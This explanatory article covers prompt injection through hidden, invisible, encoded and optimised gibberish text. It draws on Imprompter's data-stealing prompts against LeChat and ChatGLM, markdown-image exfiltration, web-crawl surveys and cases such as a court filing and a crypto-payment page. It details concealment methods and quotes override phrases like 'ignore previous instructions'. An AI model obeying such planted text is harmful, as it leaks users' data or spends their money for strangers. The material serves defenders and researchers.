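# Prompt injection through unreadable or hidden text in chatbots such as LeChat and ChatGLM

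## What prompt injection is and how a chatbot comes to obey a stranger's text

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker puts an instruction where the model will read it, and the model follows it against the interest of the user or the operator (the company that runs the chatbot). The instruction can be in a web page, an email, a file, or a ready-made prompt copied from a website. Often it is in plain English, and anyone who read it would understand its purpose. Sometimes nobody could tell its purpose by looking, because the text is invisible, encoded, or a string of gibberish that a computer search produced.

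The best-known gibberish prompts come from *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024). They made two commercial chatbots, Mistral's LeChat and Zhipu's ChatGLM, send details from a user's conversation to an outside server. To a person, the prompts look like scraps of several languages mixed with punctuation. The form in which text reaches the model helps explain why a chatbot acts on such text, or on any stranger's text.

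### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

Before each answer, the chatbot's software joins several texts into one long sequence: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, the user's new message and any material it has fetched. This sequence is the model's whole input, even though the chat window shows messages in separate bubbles.

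The software inserts role markers between the parts to label where each stretch of text comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output, which covers web pages and other outside material. The system prompt is meant to outrank the user, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. The markers began as a formatting trick. Early models only continued the text they received, so they might follow an arithmetic problem with another problem instead of the answer. Users found that they got answers if they laid out the prompt like a transcript. Developers later replaced the hand-typed labels with formal markers that only the software can insert, and came to use them for more and more purposes, including security.

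Suppose a city library runs a chatbot and instructs it in the system prompt to answer visitors briefly. A visitor gives it the address of a nearby café's website and asks when the café opens on Sunday. The software fetches the page and puts it into the sequence after a tool marker. The café's owner has added a request at the foot of the page, in white letters on a white background, for any assistant reading it to mention the excellent lemon cake. The software passes on the words without their colour. The chatbot answers that the café opens at ten and that its lemon cake is excellent. The visitor never asked about cake and cannot see why the chatbot mentioned it. The software has not malfunctioned. The opening hours and the request about cake reached the model in the same form, and a sentence about cake was a likely continuation after both.

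Programs that query a database in the language SQL used to have a similar vulnerability. If a program pasted a visitor's input into the middle of a command, the visitor could type in another command and the database would run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no separate channel for input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a model only predicts the next token, with no internal distinction between data and instructions, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a changed architecture, traces the problem to the model's first step, where an ordinary model converts a token into the same list of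 numbers whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data.

Developers train models to respect role markers, and the markers have some effect. To try to measure it, Ye and colleagues put passages of ordinary web text behind each of the five markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only from the marker's effect on that activity. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations, moved them behind the tool marker, and ran the classifier on them in four models. It still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and "tool" no more than 20 per cent. Text that reads like a user's request therefore affects the model's internal activity in much the same way as text that carries the user marker.

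The trace also predicts what the model will do. In 1,000 attempts to make a chatbot with file access upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command fixed and varied the words around it. The success rate rose from 2 per cent when the command registered as least like a user's to 70 per cent when it registered as most like a user's. The wordings in the top 5 per cent by this measure all simply stated in plain text that what followed came from the user.

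This is good evidence about readable commands in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. It may not cover gibberish, which doesn't sound like a user or anybody else, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of attack work through the same confusion.

### Typed, planted and pasted

In September 2022, Riley Goodside was experimenting with OpenAI's model GPT-3 when he asked it to translate a sentence into French. The sentence included an instruction to ignore the directions above it and print a joke instead, and the model printed the joke. It did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, though a Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" that May. Willison hoped for an interface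 that would take the instruction and the data as separate inputs, as parameterised queries do. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of current models.

Within days of his post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. In a direct injection like this, the attacker types the text into the operator's application and embarrasses the operator.

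Direct injection resembles a jailbreak, in which a user makes a model break its maker's content rules, for instance to get help building a phishing website. In practice, the two can be distinguished by who is harmed. A jailbreaker gets what they asked for, and the victim, if there is one, is neither the user nor, in any immediate way, the operator's systems. Prompt injection harms the user or the operator. Fu and colleagues make the same distinction, since they assume a benign user, while jailbreak research assumes a malicious one. Willison's March 2024 definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, instead distinguish the two by how the application is built, since prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text.

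Not everyone distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two standard threat catalogues, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and that companies advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks it covers. Buyers have reason to ask, because a filter that stops users from requesting phishing kits may do nothing about a web page containing instructions to hand over the user's address book.

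In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in material that the chatbot fetches or has to process. Until early 2023, most people had assumed that the attacker would be the one typing. An attacker can put the instruction on a website and use search-engine tricks to push the site up the results, email it to someone whose assistant reads their email, or place it in a code repository that a programming assistant draws on. Greshake and colleagues showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat, open in a browser's sidebar, followed instructions on the current page that the user could not see. The library's café is an example of indirect injection, and so is David C's job applicant, who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. In the applicant's case, the victim is the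 operator.

Users sometimes paste a stranger's text without knowing what it does. This case falls between typing and planting, and it matters a good deal for unreadable prompts. In April 2023 Roman Samoilenko described a website that intercepts the copy command and adds instructions to whatever the visitor has copied (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). Fu and colleagues imagine a job applicant, Alice, who finds a prompt on a prompt-sharing site that supposedly helps with cover letters. The prompt is gibberish, but she pastes it into LeChat along with her letter, gets an empty answer, and moves on to the next prompt. By then her name and contact details are on the attacker's server. The model received the text correctly marked as a user message, because Alice had sent it herself, so a defence that distrusts only fetched pages and files would have let it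 through.

Alice's story depends on a change Fu and colleagues made in 2024, when they turned hand-written English prompts into computed gibberish. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, sets one of their prompts beside the readable instruction it came from. The readable one is an open request for keywords from the conversation and for a web address to put them in, and a careful user would refuse to paste it. The computed version has the same effect but consists of fragments of several languages. Willison notes that people are easier to trick into pasting something whose purpose they can't see. White letters would be enough for a line on a web page that nobody reads anyway. Gibberish is useful where a person looks at the text first, or where a filter searches for familiar phrases.

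### From output to action

A model produces only tokens, so an instruction it obeys does harm beyond the conversation only if other software acts on those tokens. Most current chatbots include such software. Fu and colleagues describe these chatbots as having two parts, the model and a runtime, which provides the chat window and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The runtime scans everything the model writes. When it finds text in the format of a tool call, it pauses the model, runs the tool with the details given, inserts the result into the token sequence and lets the model continue. The user normally doesn't see the call.

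The formats vary by maker. Zhipu's GLM models write something like a Python function call, while Mistral's write JSON, a structured data format, preceded by a special token. The attacker has to know the format and get the model to reproduce it exactly, often with details from the conversation filled in. This is harder than the usual computed jailbreak, which only has to make the model open with an agreeable phrase, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply.

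The possible harm depends on the chatbot's tools. Fu and colleagues mention unwanted hotel bookings, deleted data and leaked files. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Because a tool's result is added to the sequence the model reads, an attacker can also use a short planted line to direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues described this two-stage approach in 2023.

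A chatbot without any obvious tools may still be able to send data to an attacker, because most chat windows display pictures. Models format their answers in markdown, a simple notation in which a picture consists of a short description and a web address. The chat window converts this into a web-page image, and the browser immediately contacts the address to load it, without a click from the user, as Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains. A web address can contain any text, so if a planted instruction gets the model to write the user's phone number into the address of a picture on the attacker's server, the browser sends the number to that server when it requests the picture. The picture can be a single transparent pixel, which is why Alice saw an empty answer.

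Sending private data out in this way, which security people call exfiltration, goes back to at least 2023, when Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT used the same pixel. OpenAI began to mitigate it that December. Yet in May 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT's window automatically loading markdown images whose addresses came from a web page the chatbot had just summarised. Loading such an image needs no tool in the usual sense, so an operator who lists a chatbot's tools to judge its exposure should include the chat window.

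### LeChat and ChatGLM

Both chatbots in the 2024 case still exist, though one has a new name, as does the maker of the other. LeChat (the company writes "le Chat") comes from the French firm Mistral AI. According to Mistral's *Le Chat* (2024), it had no internet access at its launch in February 2024, so a stranger's text could hardly reach it unless the user supplied it. Fu and colleagues computed their prompts for LeChat on Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model, which means that its parameters are public and anyone can run it and compute prompts on it. The attack requires only a model similar to the one behind the product.

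Mistral renamed LeChat to Vibe on 28 May 2026, announcing the change in *Vibe gets to work* (2026). Accounts and conversations carry over, and the address is still chat.mistral.ai, according to the help page *Le Chat is now Vibe*. That page lists the old turn-by-turn conversation as Vibe Chat, one of three modes, but the May announcement said that Mistral would retire it soon. Vibe Work, the main mode for office tasks, connects to Outlook, Google Workspace, SharePoint, Slack and GitHub, so it can read far more text by strangers than LeChat could at launch, and do more with it. Mistral says that users approve a plan before work starts and can open each tool call to inspect its inputs and outputs.

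ChatGLM is the name of both a family of models and the chatbot that Fu and colleagues attacked at chatglm.cn. For that attack they used GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Chinese users know the app as 智谱清言 (Zhipu Qingyan). Its App Store listing, Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology's *智谱清言*, describes it as based on ChatGLM and links to policies at chatglm.cn. The maker is usually called Zhipu or Zhipu AI in English. Its registered English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology until July 2026, when it became Z.AI Co., Ltd., as Z.AI's *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026) records. Its Chinese name stayed the same.

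The models have changed too. Mistral's *Remote agents in Vibe* names Mistral Medium 3.5 as the default in both LeChat and Vibe, and Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A gibberish prompt computed on Mistral-Nemo or GLM-4-9B in 2024 may have no effect on these successors, but they still receive their instructions and the text they read in one sequence.

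## Finding out which text reaches the chatbot and who wrote it

The model reads all its input as one sequence, so anyone securing a chatbot first needs a list of the routes by which text can enter that sequence. For each route, the list should show who can write to it and whether a person sees the text before the model does. Two chatbots with identical chat windows may need very different lists, since one may take only typed questions while the other reads its user's mail.

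### The routes in

| Route | Who can write to it | Does a person see the text first? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | The user | Yes |
| Copied prompts | Anyone who posts on a prompt marketplace or social media | Yes, though the user may not understand it |
| Links that pre-fill a prompt | Anyone who can put a link on a web page or in an email | Only if the user inspects the address before clicking |
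| Web pages | The site's operator, and anyone who can post a comment, review or advertisement there | Usually not, because the chatbot fetches the page |
| Emails | Anyone who knows the user's address | Often not, if the assistant summarises the inbox |
| Uploaded files and pictures | Whoever made or edited the file | Sometimes, but only what appears on the screen |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text reached an earlier conversation | Only if the user opens the memory settings |

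The second column is easy to fill in wrongly, because the owner of a website or mailbox often didn't write the text in it. Even if the library lets its chatbot fetch pages only from the library's own catalogue, any reader can get text to the chatbot by posting a review if the catalogue prints them. Company mailboxes and shared folders have the same weakness because they contain text from customers, suppliers and job applicants.

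A "yes" in the third column may also offer little protection. Alice, the job applicant who pasted a gibberish prompt into LeChat, saw every character of it. Fu and colleagues expect attackers to post such prompts on marketplaces like PromptBase and ShareGPT under a false description, or on social media with a teaser about what the prompts do to ChatGPT.

A pre-filled link takes less persuasion, because the user only has to click. Most major assistants accept a web address that contains a prompt. Clicking the link opens the assistant with the prompt already in the input box, and the assistant runs it. Companies have put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links taken from email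 traffic. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor. Free tools let a website owner add the button without writing code.

Many assistants now store facts and preferences and use them in later conversations, so a planted request to remember something can enter in one conversation and take effect in another. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief clicks a company's button and forgets about it. Weeks later, the finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, and it recommends that company. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a real user's memory. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

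Microsoft recommends that security teams check for this route by searching their email and chat logs for links that lead to an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The search should find the promotional prompts discovered so far, which are in plain English, but it would miss a computed prompt that contained none of those words.

### Why a box that takes any text is exposed

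The library also has an online form for booking its reading room, with a field for the date. The form's software accepts only a real date within the next three months, so a stranger can fill in the form but can't use it to submit a sentence.

The chatbot's input box has no such rule, and it is hard to think of one that would work. Visitors may write in Tamil or Polish, paste a garbled error message from the e-book app, or ask about a line of computer code. The prompts that Fu and colleagues computed look odd, but so does much of what honest users paste. A format rule strict enough to block those prompts would also block some honest users' messages.

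Once the booking software has accepted a date, it can only look it up in a calendar. Developers train a chatbot's model to carry out whatever instructions the text contains, so that one product can translate a letter and then debug a program. An attacker can exploit this ability without finding a programming error.

People also tell chatbots things that they would never enter in a booking form. This influenced what Fu and colleagues chose to attack. They surveyed existing products and found that most had a tool for opening web addresses, and that users' conversations often contained private information. An attack that steals information from the conversation through a web address would therefore apply to more products than one that books a hotel room.

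### Four questions to ask about a chatbot

An attacker's reasons for picking a target can serve a defender as a check. Fu and colleagues looked for chatbots that could load web addresses or display images, and that had an open-weight relative small enough for their own graphics processors. Put together with the routes in and the private conversation, this gives four questions:

1. Can text by strangers get in?
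2. Is private data within reach, including the conversation itself?
3. Can anything go out, through a tool or through the chat window?
4. Is a similar model open-weight?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, an attacker can't use prompt injection to steal data, although a stranger's text might still distort an answer or make the chatbot misuse a tool. The fourth question concerns only computed prompts, and a "no" to it offers little reassurance. Attackers can write readable instructions without computing anything. Fu and colleagues also point out that other researchers have computed jailbreaks without access to a model's parameters, and expect the same methods to work for prompts like their own.

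For LeChat in September 2024, the month before Fu and colleagues released their paper, all four answers were yes. Strangers' text could reach it in only a few ways. Mistral AI's *Mistral has entered the chat* (2024) announced web search and the reading of large PDF files on 18 November, so in September an instruction on a web page could not yet reach LeChat by itself. Users could upload pictures from 17 September, when Mistral AI published *AI in abundance* (2024). Otherwise, an attacker needed someone like Alice to paste the text.

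The private data was the conversation itself, in which a user who wanted help with a cover letter had already supplied a name, phone number and address. The data could leave through the chat window, which displayed markdown images. Fu and colleagues did not know exactly which model LeChat ran, but assumed that it would not differ much from Mistral-Nemo, which was public.

Meta's chatbot, meta.ai, did better on the third question. Anyone could download the model it was based on, Llama 3.1, but the chatbot's software removed every web address the model produced. Fu and colleagues built their own Llama chatbot with a web tool and attacked that instead. They also computed pictures that carry an attack, but found no commercial chatbot that met all their criteria for testing them.

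An operator has to check again which text reaches the chatbot, and who wrote it, whenever the product changes. The November 2024 update let much more text reach LeChat, because a stranger's text could now arrive through a page that turned up in a search, without a user pasting anything.

### Planted instructions on the public web

The most detailed evidence on how likely a chatbot is to encounter a planted instruction comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The study used about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

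They searched it for 3,963 phrases, most of them variations on known attacks such as "ignore previous instructions". This produced 27,860 matches, many of them harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and placement, inspected examples in a browser, and judged unclear matches individually. They kept 12,075 matches on 9,676 pages.

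That is about eight pages in every million, from only 285 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues call prompt injection on the web widespread, which seems too strong. A chatbot that opened pages at random would almost never meet one of these pages, but chatbots don't choose pages at random, and the rate varied by type of site. It was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and higher for job listings, shopping and web hosting. The text also tends to persist. About two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already contained an injection then.

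The sites' own operators wrote 81 per cent of the injections. Another 18 per cent were in material that others had supplied for publication, such as job postings, and 2 per cent were in comments and similar contributions from users. Checking only user comments would therefore miss most injections, at least of the plainly worded kind.

To study the authors' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. An injection could count under more than one aim:

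| Aim | Injections, out of 15,387 |
|---|---|
| Spoiling the output, for example by demanding random numbers | 8,894 |
| Forbidding the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing bots, for example by asking for a telltale word | 3,096 |
| Unclear, beyond replacing the model's task | 2,632 |
| Gaining praise, citations or links | 1,521 |
| Obtaining secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

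Many of these injections would not seriously harm a chatbot's user. A photographer who tells AI systems not to train on a portfolio, for example, is defending it against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Data theft, the purpose of the attack on LeChat, accounts for less than one injection in a thousand.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the planted prompts. They picked 100 prompts, each on a different page, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the page's HTML code, the server's complete response, and an outline of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read all 5,200 outputs and found that the models had followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6 per cent.

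Models obeyed much more often when they were given the page as plain text: in 3.9 per cent of runs, against 1.1 per cent with HTML or the outline and 0.2 per cent with the complete response. Small models given plain text obeyed in 8 per cent. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because the code shows a model when a sentence sits in a comment or a hidden part of the page, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. This matters to operators whose software strips pages down before the model reads them. However, the comparison makes the longer forms look safer than they are, because about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of those with the complete response ended in an error when the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

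The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot with tools would act on a planted instruction. Common Crawl also misses most pages behind a login, and a site can show AI agents different text from what everybody else sees. The list of 3,963 phrases is a more serious limit for unreadable prompts, because a gibberish prompt like those from 2024 would normally contain none of them. About 87 per cent of the injections found were invisible to visitors, but all of them were in recognisable English once a program had extracted the text. The study therefore gives a minimum for one kind of injection, and no estimate of how many computed prompts are on the web.

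Google also searched Common Crawl for a list of phrases, then used its model Gemini to sort the matches and human reviewers to check them. It repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no totals, so the rise may have started from a small number. Most of what it found looked like pranks, experiments by individual site owners, or attempts to get a business recommended. One site tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

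A count also depends on what the researchers accept as an injection. HTTP headers, for example, are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched 217 million responses from Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but she counted only 30 of the cases as injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues treated every header containing one of their phrases as an injection and found more than 5,000 in Common Crawl. The figures are hard to compare because Khodayari and colleagues also searched more pages and counted every occurrence, and a site can send the same header with thousands of pages.

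### In court, in the inbox and at the checkout

In the second half of 2026, reporters and security firms described several cases of planted instructions outside the laboratory. The instructions were real, but none of the accounts identifies a victim.

In late July, a plaintiff without a lawyer who was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut filed court documents containing white text in 3-point type (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). The text was an instruction for any AI model reviewing the filing to agree with it. Somebody at the court noticed that the pages had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings and looked more closely. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., said that the court doesn't use AI to handle its paperwork, so the instruction could not have influenced the case. He still issued a 14-page sanction decision, in which he wrote that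 a filing's integrity rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote".

The plaintiff told Koebler that the text was an audit that would prove the court was using AI if it was, and that nobody would ever discover the instruction if it wasn't. The court used no AI, but a person discovered the instruction.

To attack an assistant that summarises email, an attacker needs only the user's address. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July of that year. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda analysed in October 2026, which targeted both the reader and the reader's assistant in a single message. The sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by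 reputation. It contained a password-protected attachment for the reader, with the password in the message, and a hidden instruction that could make the assistant's summary present the email as genuine or urgent. A reader who had overlooked the email might then go back and open it.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden request for the assistant to add a false task to its summary. The task was for the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant would not need a payment tool, because the employee would send the money. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not mention any assistant that followed the hidden instructions.

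The payment-seeking web pages come closest to proven harm. Zscaler, another security firm, found a site that posed as documentation for a Python software library. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the attackers pushed the site up the search results and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. An AI agent visiting for programming help would read that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, followed by directions for paying into a cryptocurrency wallet. A director at Zscaler suggested to SC Media that the attackers chose a small sum to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

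Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, and tested it on the site in a closed environment with 26 models. Four paid, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. In a second test, on a site that impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. None of the models made this mistake when they were also given the address of the real DeBank, Mascellino reports.

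These tests show that the pages can work on an agent that has permission to spend money, but not that anyone's agent has paid. SC Media reported that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the 0.0012 ether specified on the page. The attacker also used the site to try to deceive human developers, so the payments may have nothing to do with AI.

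## What a human reviewer can and cannot see

The court in Connecticut found the hidden instruction because somebody thought the pages looked too empty. White text takes up space, so it can leave a gap that a careful reader may notice. Other methods leave no gap, and with some the whole prompt is visible but its purpose is not clear. There are four kinds of concealment, and an operator who relies on people to check text should know which ones those people could catch.

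| Kind | What a person sees | What the model receives | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden by layout | A normal page, perhaps with a gap | The instruction in plain words | Words in the extracted text that are missing from the page |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Normal text with no gap | The normal text plus extra tokens | A character count that is too high for the visible text |
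| Encoded text | A block of meaningless letters and digits | The same block, which the model may be able to decode | Decoding it |
| Optimised gibberish | Scraps of words and punctuation | The same scraps | It looks odd, but nothing in it reveals its purpose |

An attacker can also combine these, for instance by encoding an instruction in invisible characters.

### Text hidden by layout

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of AI agents at home, published a fake council web page about bin collections. It contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it, which he describes in *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026). One was to email his configuration files to an outside address, and another was to tell him that the £52 subscription was free. He left one instruction visible and hid the other five in white text on a white background, in a block that the page's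 styling kept browsers from displaying, in a one-pixel element, in an image's description, and in a comment in the page's code.

Four of the six reached the model: the visible note, the white text, the undisplayed block and the one-pixel element. A web page contains text and styling rules for the text's colour, size and position. A browser applies the rules before showing the page. A text extractor, the program that prepares a page for a language model, collects the text but ignores the rules, so it also collects words the rules would hide. In Saxton's test, those words looked just like the collection days when they reached the model. The extractor left out the comment and the image description only because neither counts as page text.

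Programs differ in which hidden content they pass to the model. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the browser maker Brave against Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Brave's researchers hid instructions in white text or in comments in a page's code. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet carried out the instructions, which included fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. An operator therefore has to check which hidden content their own extractor keeps.

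A model that receives a hidden instruction doesn't necessarily obey it. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could write files and send email. Each time he got the right answer and a list of the four instructions, labelled as untrusted text. None was carried out. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers containing hidden instructions. The instructions had a negligible effect on most of the leading models, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long ones near the beginning or middle of longer papers. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible.

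PDF files have the same weakness, because software can extract their text whether or not it shows on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, made an algebra quiz with five printed problems and a sixth that existed only in the extractable text. He asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem and pointed out that it was not on the printed page. Neither complied with stranger hidden requests in the same file, such as one for a cryptographic signature. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that assistants may be more likely to follow a hidden addition that fits the user's task than an obvious command.

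*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes nine ways of hiding text in PDFs and web pages. Besides matching the text to the background colour or making it tiny, an author can cover it with a picture, place it beyond the edge of the page, or put it on a layer that is switched off. An altered font can also display different letters from the ones in the file, which are the ones software extracts. Programs can extract different text from the same PDF. ChatGPT could read text on a switched-off layer and text placed far enough outside the page, but the common conversion tool pdftotext skipped both, so a reviewer who checked such a file with pdftotext would miss the hidden text.

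Of the 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on the public web, 10,779 were in comments, HTTP headers or data meant for search engines, which a browser never displays. The other 4,608 were in ordinary parts of a page. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser, 2,939 of the instructions were still there, and only 236 were visible. The most common way to hide them was a text colour close to the background. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, so a person could probably make out some of the text they counted as hidden.

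The most reliable sign of text hidden by layout is a mismatch between the page and its extracted text. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, checks for this automatically. When it finds a passage that resembles an instruction, it runs character recognition on an image of that part of the page and compares the result with the passage. Any words missing from the result are hidden. This worked on all 26 test documents, whichever method Murray had used to hide the text. Character recognition could sometimes read almost-white letters on white that a person would miss, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas first.

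People can make the same comparison by reading the extracted text beside the page. Reading the extracted text alone is not enough, because turning a PDF into plain text can discard the colours, positions and layers that would show that text was hidden (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026, *CrackedPDFs*). A hidden attack then looks the same as one that an article quotes openly.

### Invisible characters

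Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. Some characters have no shape of their own. For example, a zero-width character can mark where a word may break. A variation selector can turn a plain tick into a coloured emoji, but after an ordinary letter it changes nothing on the screen. It is still part of the text. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* that it survives copying and pasting and that the model receives it as tokens, usually three or four for each selector.

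A reviewer can't find invisible characters by comparing the page with the extracted text, as they would for text hidden by layout, because both look normal. Invisible characters do add to the character count, so a two-word greeting that is several hundred characters long contains something else. A program that lists each character's Unicode number will show what it is. Software can also remove invisible characters, but emoji and several Indian scripts need some of them.

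In August 2024, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published an attack on Microsoft Copilot that used an old set of invisible characters called Unicode Tags. The attack combined hidden text with hyperlinks to extract personal information. Invisible characters can therefore hide information in a chatbot's output as well as its input.

The most detailed test of whether models follow invisible instructions is Marcus Graves's *Reverse CAPTCHA* (March 2026). The title refers to reversing the usual CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and programs can't, by using text that only the program can read. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer. He encoded the instruction in two ways. One used Unicode Tags, which include an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter. The other wrote each letter in binary as eight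 zero-width characters, with one kind for 0 and another for 1, so a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters between the first two words of the question.

He also varied how much the system prompt told the model:

- nothing about hidden text;
- that certain characters were present and encoded an instruction;
- the full rules for decoding them;
- the full rules, with the hidden instruction reworded as an open attack that told the model to ignore everything before it.

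Five models answered the questions, with and without a tool for running Python code, for a total of 8,308 outputs. Graves counted a model as compliant only if its output contained the hidden answer and not the real one. These are the averages over both encodings and all four levels of hint:

| Model | Complied without the code tool | Complied with the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
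| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models used it to decode the characters, and most of the compliant outputs with the tool contained a few lines of decoding code. Which encoding worked better depended on the model's maker. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 complied in about 70 per cent of trials with zero-width characters and almost never with Tags. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4 complied every time with Tags and in 48 to 68 per cent of trials with zero-width characters. Graves suspects this is because the makers split text into tokens differently, but he did not check.

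The high compliance rates depended on hints in the system prompt, which a stranger who plants text on a web page can't edit. In three of the four conditions, this prompt told the model that an instruction was hidden in the text. Without hints, compliance was between 0 and 11 per cent with the code tool and at most 1.1 per cent without it. Graves treats the hinted results as a measure of what the models can decode. They matter for security mainly when an attacker can also influence the surrounding instructions, for example by supplying the description of a tool that the chatbot uses. An attacker could also try putting a hint in the visible part of a page, where a reviewer could read it, but Graves did not test this.

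An 11 per cent rate would still be serious for a chatbot that runs code and reads many pages. But that rate is for a harmless instruction, and models might be more likely to resist a request for private data. When the hidden text was worded as an attack, compliance fell from 32 to 24 per cent for Opus and from 12 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.2, but rose from 44 to 60 per cent for Sonnet. The comparison is uneven because the attack wording always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the harmless wording include trials without any hints. The hints alone could explain Sonnet's rise, and the attack wording probably reduced compliance by Opus and GPT-5.2 more than these figures show.

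### Encoded text and gibberish

A reviewer can see encoded text but has to convert it to understand it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections, has a category for instructions that a reviewer can't understand without translation, decoding or reconstruction. The simplest case is an instruction in a language the reviewer doesn't know. Another is an instruction written in Base64, a common way of writing computer data in letters and digits. A model may be able to read the instruction directly, or it may use a code tool to decode it, as the models in Graves's test did.

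A block of Base64 looks to a reviewer much like the encoded attachments, pictures and keys that emails and web pages legitimately contain. A reviewer who decodes it gets a readable sentence and can judge it like any other, so review can work if the reviewer recognises the encoding and has time to check every such block. Encryption makes this harder, and Arntz (2026) reported in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that researchers had used encrypted instructions to get past safety checks in Grok and Gemini.

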